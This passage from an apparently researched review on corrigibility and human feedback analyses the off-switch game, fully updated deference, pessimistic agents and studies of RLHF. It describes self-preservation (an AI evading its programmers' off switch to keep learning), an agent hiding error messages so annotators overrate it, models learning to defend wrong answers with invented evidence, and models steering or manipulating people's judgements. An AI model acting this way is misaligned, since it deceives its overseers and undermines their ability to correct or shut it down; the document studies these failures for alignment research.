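Here h′(U) is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, so its average is a rough measure of how sensible their decisions are. P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices tend to match what is good for them, but not when the robot is confident and the person often overrules it for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025)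 considers people who cannot rank some outcomes, perhaps because they hold several sets of values.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but making it as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use. The loss from underconfidence grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

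The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that even a well-meaning AI with a rational user may sometimes do better by not asking. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

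| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information, or the AI less, can sometimes make the AI defer less. So an AI that knows things its user doesn't may have a legitimate reason to bypass her, and from the outside that reason could be hard to distinguish from a bad one. Telling her which code it has would be the best remedy in this example, but Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can also reduce deference.

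### Planning for the worst plausible case

In the off-switch game, the AI averages over what the person might want. A more cautious AI could use pessimism, scoring each option by the low end of its plausible values. Cohen and Hutter (2020) formalize this idea in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

Their agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow from its actions, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until together they have a probability of more than β, such as 0.95. It scores each policy by the worst expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the policy with the best score:

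π = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν(π)

M_β is the set of models the agent kept, and V_ν(π) is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is correct. Suppose the photo assistant used this rule and now assigns probability 0.8 to plan A being good. With β = 0.7, it would keep only the favourable hypothesis and choose plan A. With β = 0.9, it would keep both hypotheses, score plan A at −20, and choose plan B.

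An agent like this tries few new things, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. Before acting, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate the mentor's score. If that score beats the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's best worst-case score is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero.

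Their safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event E, and imagine a model that agrees with the truth in every respect until E happens, after which rewards are 0 forever. No observation can count against this gloomy model more than against the true one, because they make identical predictions until E occurs. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the gloomy model in its set. Any plan that causes E then scores 0, so the agent does something else or hands over to the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

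1 − (1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the probability it gave the gloomy model at the start. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it, provided the agent's list of models is rich enough to include the gloomy one. If E is an AI threatening a user to get a better rating, and the mentor would never do this, the agent probably never will either.

This is the strongest guarantee relevant to manipulation in the literature on cautious learning, but it is hard to achieve. If w_E is 0.01, then β has to be 0.9999 to make the guarantee 99%, and odder events will have smaller starting probabilities, so they require a β even closer to 1. Nobody can compute the agent's beliefs exactly except in very simple worlds, but developers can approximate the idea by training several reward models and distrusting answers on which the models disagree.

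The guarantee also doesn't cover familiar tricks, and flattery becomes familiar once the mentor has flattered a single user. If trainers reliably reward flattery, every plausible model will predict that it will be rewarded, so the agent will flatter them even when it assumes the worst case. Pessimism protects against rewards the agent is unsure of getting, but protecting against rewards that people give by mistake requires treating their feedback as evidence about something else.

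### If the model of the trainer is wrong

Like Everitt and colleagues' direct learning, this approach needs a model of how feedback depends on what people want. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not learn people's actual preferences.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single programming error can remove the benefit of an AI's uncertainty. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the family of models behind the off-switch game.) In one example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, so only the person knows whether the risky action is worth 2 or −50. The two values of θ are equally likely, and the AI correctly treats them that way. But one time in ten, a programmer has made a sign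 error and the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then seems to be worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the AI takes it whatever the person says about θ. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs the 2 the person could gain at best.

Telling the faulty AI to shut down does not help its user, because the AI treats the instruction as more information about θ. If programmers hard-code the AI to obey the instruction, the user can get 0.9 on average by asking for the safe action and shutting the AI down if it takes the risky one. Even that fails if the AI can avoid situations where the instruction works. Carey concludes that developers need a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes.

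Uncertainty about values protects only against mistakes the designers allowed for, so it cannot be the only protection. Its defenders can fairly reply that almost any method fails when its code is wrong, but people want to be able to correct an AI mainly because its designers may have made mistakes.

In the photo example, the assistant's estimate of its own influence is an assumption of this kind. Suppose that its glowing descriptions always secure approval, whether or not plan A is good, but the assistant assumes that each has only an independent 1/2 chance of doing this. Each approval then multiplies the odds that plan A is good by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Three approvals raise its belief from 0.5 to 0.77, just enough for it to choose plan A, although it has learned nothing about the plan. A better model would keep the 1/2 estimate but treat persuasiveness as a lasting trait, present in every conversation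 or in none. Under that model, three approvals raise the belief only to 0.6, and ten bring it back to about 0.53, because unbroken approval is a sign that the assistant has been steering.

Armstrong calls such assumptions "bridging assumptions" in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a blog post replying to fellow AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. If someone keeps ordering the same hot pot and recommends it to friends, they probably like it. But if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant, their enthusiasm is much weaker evidence that they like it.

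Shah argued that in an assistance game, where a person and an AI share one fixed but unknown reward function, the AI's best policy cannot rig what it learns. Armstrong answers that a prior with an updating rule can still be rigged. An AI that treats what its programmer says as final can choose the outcome by controlling what the programmer says, as in the example of the two guards.

In Armstrong's harder case, the AI doesn't cheat. A person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. An AI that assumes people always know what they want has to find a reward function consistent with both facts. In one such function, heroin is bad if the AI asks first and good if it doesn't. The AI might then conclude, by valid Bayesian reasoning, that it should force heroin on the person without asking. A blanket ban on changing people's tastes would prevent this,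 but it would also stop the AI from persuading someone to try strawberries that they would come to love. Someone has to decide what distinguishes the two cases and build that distinction into the updating rule.

In the comments, Shah largely agrees. The claim was only that an optimal policy in an assistance game does not rig its learning relative to the game's own prior, and Shah accepts that a bad prior or updating rule can cause harm in other ways. This leaves assistance games in roughly the same position as Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable learning. An AI that updates correctly gains nothing by steering what it learns, but someone has to specify what correct updating is, and that specification includes many of the judgements about human values that developers hoped the AI would learn.

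### When the uncertainty runs out

An AI that defers to people because it is uncertain about what they value may eventually have no reason to defer, since learning reduces that uncertainty. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, starts with an AI that is unsure which of three reward functions is right and believes its programmers know. It has begun to pursue one of them when it sees the programmers approaching the off switch. It infers that this function is wrong and that the other two are now equally likely. Suppose its best compromise between those two would score 4 under either, while the programmers would score 6 if they switched it off and pursued the right one themselves. If those were the only options, it would want them to switch it off. But it could also evade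 them, study their behaviour until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one itself. If that would score 9, it will evade them.

This can happen before the AI finishes learning. If it can foresee that it will one day know enough to act alone, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off until then. If designers try to prevent this by making the AI believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right function, it will also have no reason to think that people would do better than it would, and so no reason to defer to them.

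This is harmless if the AI's learning leads it to the right values. But if its rules for learning are wrong, it will become certain of the wrong values and treat every protest as something it has already taken into account. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and would welcome people's opinions on it, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

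Uncertainty can also stop shrinking before the AI has found the right answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for an assistant that infers a person's goals by watching what they do. If every action that is best for the person's real goal is also among the best for some other goal, the assistant's confidence in the real goal stays below a fixed limit after it sees such an action, even if the person never makes mistakes. The remaining doubt may not make the AI defer, because, as Arbital points out, an AI that concludes it cannot learn any more will act on the average of the remaining possibilities.

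The objection is strongest against a very capable AI that can learn nearly everything its rules allow. It is weaker against a system whose users keep bringing new problems, because it will still have much to learn about them. Ward suggests a more lasting reply: modeling people as uncertain about their own preferences, or modeling those preferences as changing with time and context. An AI that expects people's values to change has a reason to keep asking about them. This would also help with Shah's objection to the shared value prior, that an AI will lose its reason to protect other people's feedback once it has learned enough from it. But if the AI's actions can affect how people's values change, designers still have to decide which of the changed values count, as they did for Bob and Derek.

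Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* calls for an AI with something more like humility than ordinary uncertainty. The AI would accept that its whole formula for learning values may be mistaken in a way that it cannot treat as one more possibility to average over, and would therefore let its programmers observe and correct it. Nobody has a generally accepted way to build such an AI. Until someone does, Carey's separate shutdown module looks like a necessary addition to uncertainty about values.

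### Inaction and early mistakes

Pessimism can leave an AI doing very little. The photo assistant scores plan A at −20 as long as it counts the bad hypothesis as plausible, so it keeps sorting new photos even if the user has wanted the whole archive reorganised for years. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Inaction can also be unsafe. A medical adviser that says nothing because every recommendation has a bad worst case may leave a patient untreated.

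Asking is often a better form of caution than refusing to act. In the photo example, a neutral question raised the expected value from 3 to 3.5. But if the interruption itself takes away more than 0.5 in value for the user, the assistant should not ask. The main results about the off-switch game likewise depend on feedback being no burden to the human. Cohen and Hutter's mentor has to be available whenever the agent calls, and their proof does not show how long it takes for the calls to become rare.

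Discounting feedback can also preserve early mistakes, because an AI that learns less from later feedback relies more on what it believed first. Suppose the assistant starts with a belief of 0.2 that plan A is good, but the user does want the plan and honestly approves it three times. If the assistant took her at her word, its belief would rise to 0.94. If it assumes a 1/2 chance that each approval was caused by the assistant itself, its belief rises to only 0.46 and it still refuses. This would be maddening for the user, who has already said three times what she wants.

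The discount applies only when the user approves. If she disapproves, the assistant should update as far as a naive one would, because its glowing description could only have pushed her towards approving. A learner that allows for its possible influence on people will therefore update more slowly on praise than on complaints, so it will correct the mistake of doing too much faster than the mistake of doing too little. That is the right priority here, because wrongly choosing plan A over plan B leads to a loss of 23, compared with 7 for the opposite mistake.

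That protection depends on the AI knowing which answer it has been pushing people toward. Cursor's coding agent got more reward by putting off risky edits, so an agent in its position might describe an edit in a way that made programmers say no. It would then have to distrust their refusals but still trust their approval.

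## Does the learner's behaviour change the feedback people give?

An AI must be able to estimate how much its behaviour changes people's feedback before it can discount approval it may have secured by influencing them. Some of the most direct evidence of this effect comes from interactive training, in which a person watches an agent act and rewards or punishes each step.

### The same step, praised or punished

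In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the person gave feedback on a slider that ran from punishments such as a mild electric shock (scored as low as −50) to rewards such as treats (up to +50).

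Each dog made the trip three times. On the first two trips it behaved as described, but on the third every dog took the detour. Everyone therefore saw the same first step on that trip, and only the dog's history differed. People who had been watching a bad dog gave the step +9.8 on average. Those who had been watching an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those with a good dog gave it −10.8. The last two averages differed significantly from the first but not from each other.

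People seem to have judged the step partly by whether it improved on what the dog usually did. MacGlashan and colleagues propose to model such feedback with the advantage function,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

where Q^π(s, a) is the total reward to expect after action a in situation s, and V^π(s) is the total to expect if the learner simply follows its current policy π. Suppose the green route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then earns 6 − 0 = +6 from a dog that usually crosses the green and 6 − 10 = −4 from a dog that usually takes the shortest route. For a dog that always takes the detour the formula gives 0, which is a poor match for the −18.3 that people gave. They may have been punishing the alright dog for failing to improve.

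Feedback of this kind causes trouble for methods such as TAMER, which treat it as a fixed label on an action. When a trainer stops praising a habit because the agent has mastered it, TAMER can unlearn the habit. Such feedback may also let a learner earn praise for mediocre work by doing bad work first. If the trainer followed the formula exactly, the learner would gain nothing overall, because the average advantage of a policy's own actions is always zero. The learner would have to keep lapsing and recovering, and the trainer would punish each lapse. But a trainer who overlooked the lapses would still praise the recoveries. The experiment doesn't show an agent learning to do this, because the researchers programmed the dog's every step, and the dog learned nothing from the feedback.

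### Pupils that misbehave or display their doubts

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed one group of agents to play Tetris worse when their trainers seemed to be losing attention. The less feedback a trainer had recently given, the more likely the agent was to place a piece where it predicted the trainer would not want it. Agents in a second group misbehaved on a schedule copied from another trainer's session, so the timing of their bad moves did not depend on their own trainer. Agents in a third group always made the move they predicted their trainer would like best. The researchers expected the first group to get the most feedback, on the principle that problems attract attention.

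Among all the trainers, misbehaving did not get the agent significantly more feedback. Both groups of misbehaving agents also played worse in the end than the well-behaved ones. Because misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that always plays badly, the researchers also looked at just the 36 people who had trained their agents reasonably well. The expected pattern appeared only in this subset, and the difference between the first group of misbehaving agents and the well-behaved agents was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Knox and colleagues present misbehaviour as a tool for getting more feedback, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

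In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers told 27 people that they were teaching an agent and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned equally well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies in which annotators did change their judgements when they believed their answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own opinions to teach it a norm.

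Li, Whiteson and colleagues got larger effects by changing what trainers could see, in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. They had 51 people train Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about its moves. The agent counted as uncertain when its situation was unlike the three most similar ones in which it had received feedback, so any feedback, good or bad, would lower the bar.

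| Chart shown | Training time, compared with no chart | Amount of feedback, compared with no chart | Lines the trained agent cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 2.2 times more | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 1.3 times more | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

Trainers who saw the uncertainty chart gave the most feedback, but their agents performed worst. Li and colleagues suspect that these trainers were trying to lower the uncertainty shown on the chart instead of improving the agent's play. The differences in final performance were not statistically significant, so the chart may not have harmed performance. In the uncertainty group, trainers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73), which would fit the idea that they were trying to reduce the agent's uncertainty. But this was one of 24 correlations the researchers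 calculated, and few people filled in the questionnaire.

These results matter for proposals that an uncertain AI should ask people for guidance. Showing people that the AI is uncertain can make them more willing to help but also distract them from the task. In this experiment, though, the researchers designed the charts, and the learning algorithm had no control over them or access to what they displayed.

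### Choices people do not remember making

Annotators who compare two chatbot replies usually know nothing about the learner's history. Their judgements could still be easy to shift if they have no firm view of which reply is better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a method from psychology. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, then were shown the face they had rejected and asked to explain why they had chosen it. They noticed the switch only 13% of the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

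Wu recruited 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies, 20 pairs each. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen reply and asked why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice. People did not report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person had picked a reply explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed a reply that said Lucifer was itself a planet, and the person praised it for being "specific and accurate".

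That person was not typical, as only 21% of the explanations drew on the reply that had been swapped in. Another 34.5% matched the reply the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". AI models sorted the explanations, with some manual checking, so these shares are approximate. But they suggest that many people who missed a swap still remembered something of their original preference. Nine people reported no swaps during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

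The swap also came after the choice. A real training pipeline would have stored the original answer by then, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's label changed. Wu points to earlier studies in which the false choice influenced people's later choices, including one where it shifted their voting intentions. If the same happens to annotators, an interface that misreports their choices could change their later labels. The experiment didn't test this, and the deception didn't involve a learning AI.

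In other studies, annotators corrected labels that an AI had suggested, so they saw its output before they answered. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions pulled crowdworkers' labels towards its own on a deliberately ambiguous task. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling video accepted only 24.2% of the suggested segments unchanged, but they deleted none, so the suggestions may still have determined where they looked. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who liked AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. However, the accuracy of the first three sets of suggestions had no effect on how people handled the next seven, which shows a limit to this kind of influence. These studies come closer to a learner influencing its own trainers, because the model's output caused the shift, but they did not test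 whether a model would learn to make suggestions that people accept.

### Replacing people with AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of annotators. Wu tested fifteen of them, from 2024 or 2025, on 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose one reply from each pair and explained why. The next message calmly thanked it for choosing the other and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false choice at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

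The models could reread their first answer, so they may have noticed the mistake just by comparing two pieces of text. When Wu had them first give a choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted significantly more of the false choices. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all of the false choices.

Open disagreement changed the models' choices much more often than misreporting did. When the message named the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This median covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. The message gave no reasons for its claim, although changing your mind when someone objects can be reasonable. A learner judged by such a model could therefore do well by confidently praising its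 own output. Wu's test did not cover that case, because the pressure came from the person running the conversation rather than from the output being judged.

### How many bad labels it takes

Wu tested how much unreliable labels damage reward models by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of about 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data and tested them on unaltered comparisons. One measure was the reward margin, the average score of the preferred replies minus that of the rejected ones. It fell by half when about 16% of the labels were swapped in the smaller model's training data, and about 33% in the larger model's.

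The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures come apart. If people prefer reply A with probability p, and someone swaps a random share s of the labels, A will win in the data with probability

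s + (1 − 2s)p

With a margin of 2, A wins a comparison with probability 0.88. Swapping 20% of the labels at random lowers that to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.73, which corresponds to a margin of about 1. The margin roughly halves, but A still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. With enough data, random swaps can't reverse a ranking as long as they affect fewer than half the labels.

This makes a halved margin less alarming than it sounds, since a reward model with smaller margins may still rank replies correctly, but the rankings also got worse. With 30% of labels swapped, the reward model disagreed with the one trained on clean data on about a fifth of the pairs. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean model. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption grew and vanished when half the labels were wrong,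 as expected, since such labels contain no information. Even the reward model trained on those labels gave its picks higher scores the more replies it had to choose from, so its own scores did not show the failure.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost destroyed the reward signal, but swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. The AI judges were easiest to fool when their preference was weak. Influence that works mainly on weak preferences could therefore do more harm than its frequency suggests.

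Random swaps, however, are a poor model of manipulation. Errors that annotators share, such as trusting a confident tone, all skew the labels in the same direction, so the margin would stay large. Accuracy measured against the same annotators' labels would also stay high.

### Designers who shift judgements on purpose

Researchers who build feedback interfaces can steer people's judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared short clips of the vehicle. One clip might show it picking up coins while driving the wrong way, and another might show it heading straight for the destination without collecting anything. The first clip is better if you count the points earned during the clip, but the second is better if you judge how close each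 decision came to the best one available.

RLHF algorithms have to assume some such rule, and most assume that people count points. These researchers tried to make people follow the assumed rule, whereas the usual response to a bad assumption is to improve the algorithm. They taught everyone the point values and then tried several ways of steering people's judgements. The table gives the share of judgements that matched each rule, without and then with steering.

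| Method of steering | Counting points | Judging decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying each clip's score under the rule | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching people the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching the rule in one game, then testing in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the scores worked even though nobody told people to use them. But this method requires knowing the true reward function, which is what RLHF is meant to learn. Changing the question is much easier. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards counting points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" made little difference, perhaps because most people were already judging that way. In a version of the game with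 random teleports, a question meant to promote a third rule significantly moved people towards judging decisions instead.

The effects of wording are the least certain, because each group in that experiment had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests also treated every judgement as independent, although judgements by the same person tend to be alike. The effects of displaying scores are more reliable, because about 40 people saw each version.

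Every group learned the same point values, so the feedback changed while the goal stayed fixed. This isn't obviously manipulation, because the aim was to make people's answers easier for an algorithm to interpret, and in most of the comparisons the algorithm did learn better reward functions from the steered answers. But a chatbot that asks users for feedback in its own words also chooses the question. If training rewarded it for favourable answers, it could learn by trial and error which wording elicits them, with no designer to check whether the answers had become more informative.

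### How far a model can shift beliefs

The largest experiments on AI influence measure people's beliefs and choices, not their feedback. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or read cards that favoured one side. The model had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In one condition, its instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, the instructions told it not to deceive anyone.

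Among people who began on the opposite side, these shares switched:

| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Discussing investments with the model also made people more likely to stake money on them. About 60% of those who had done so staked some of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. The model had no significant effect on whether people gave up part of a bonus to try a supplement. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so participants had no experience of them, and their opinions may have changed more easily than they would have about real ones.

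Much of this influence may have been ordinary persuasion. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was not, but the share of people who switched sides did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of belief, and casting some group as the enemy with more. The model may have used fear and guilt more often on people who were already resisting, so these correlations don't show what effect the tactics had.

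The studies show that a recent model can influence people when told to. The researchers gave it that goal, and nobody trained it on the participants' reactions, so the studies don't show that it would learn to influence people from feedback.

Participants rated the model afterwards on a five-point scale, and these ratings are the closest thing in the studies to user feedback. In the policy studies, people rated the manipulative version 4.24 for helpfulness and the other version 4.25. They rated the manipulative version slightly lower for balance, at 3.50 against 3.70. On investments, the version instructed to manipulate scored higher for helpfulness, at 4.06 against 3.90. If a developer had trained the model on the helpfulness ratings alone, the training would have done almost nothing to discourage manipulation.

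## Does training on annotators' approval teach models to mislead them?

Annotators often see only part of what an AI did, so training can reward it for misleading them even if nothing it does changes their opinions. ChatGPT may read web pages before it answers, but the people who rate the answer don't see everything it read. A coding agent can leave a log thousands of lines long that nobody reads in full. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what an AI learns from RLHF in this situation.

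### Judging by what the log shows

In their model, an annotator sees some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever course of events seems better under that belief. Write G(s) for the true total reward of a course of events s. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the annotator saw everything, so with enough comparisons it learns a different function:

G_obs(s) = the average of G over what the annotator thinks may have happened, given what they saw of s

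A policy trained on G_obs maximises how good its behaviour looks. The annotator overestimates s when G_obs(s) is greater than G(s) and underestimates it when G_obs(s) is smaller, in both cases by the difference between the two. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults a policy can have compared with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimate and looks better as a result. It shows overjustification if it reduces the average underestimate but achieves less true reward.

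Overjustification is the less obvious fault, since informing people is usually good. The paper uses the analogy of a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the full hour on the details would tell the adviser more about the work but leave no time to plan.

One of the paper's examples can produce both faults. An agent has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user, and can now try installing CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a few characters to its command that hide any error message, and hiding a failure subtracts another 1. The annotator reads only the log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped there,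 for a value of 1, or tried, failed and hidden the error, for a value of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The table compares each policy's true value with the value two annotators assign it. The annotators differ in how strongly they suspect a hidden failure when the log is silent.

| Policy | True value | Value to an annotator with 50% suspicion | Value to an annotator with 90% suspicion |
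|---|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

If the annotator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure, they score the log (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −5) = −2. A visible failure scores −4, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The agent stops hiding them once the annotator's suspicion exceeds 5/6, because a silent log then scores below −4.

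But an annotator's suspicion can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, trying openly is worth −2.5 and the agent should stop after the drivers. The annotator with 90% suspicion still gives the silent log −4.4, so RLHF leads to overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

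Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways for this kind of training to go wrong, in the following sense. Suppose RLHF settles on a policy that looks better than a truly optimal one but achieves less. Then that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided the same events always produce the same observations. The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

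If the apparent value is higher and the true value is lower, either the overestimate has risen or the underestimate has fallen.

The theorem doesn't establish how large these effects will be. They would disappear if the annotator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved. In the example, an annotator who knew that the agent always tried and always hid its failures would treat every silent log as a failure and score it −5. Annotators could approach this ideal by learning from experience, but it is hard for them to learn from errors the agent hides.

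Developers could instead give the learning algorithm information about what annotators see and believe. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated annotators in four cases where ordinary RLHF had missed the best policy. The adjusted method found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one success to luck. In the fourth case, the comparisons lacked the necessary information because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was prepared to hide an error. No comparison could therefore separate the values of those two outcomes. The method also needs an accurate account of each annotator's beliefs, much like the model of the trainer required by Everitt and colleagues' direct learning.

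### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained small language models of about 7 billion parameters each on two tasks.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

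For the reading task, the researchers used a task-specific reward model trained on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with one another (r = 0.63).

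After training, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Their judgements played no part in training, so the models could not have learned the weaknesses of these particular people.

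RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their answers more often.

| Measure | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Share of judgements that were mistaken | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

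The last row gives the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming.

The models had become better at defending mistakes. Before RLHF, a model might switch from arguing for one answer to arguing for the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic figures, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. In one case the evaluators missed the mistake in its program, which passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, even though they caught the mistake in a program the model wrote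 before RLHF, which passed 58.3%.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. A few gullible people don't explain it either, because error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every set-up. The programming result is statistically less certain, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

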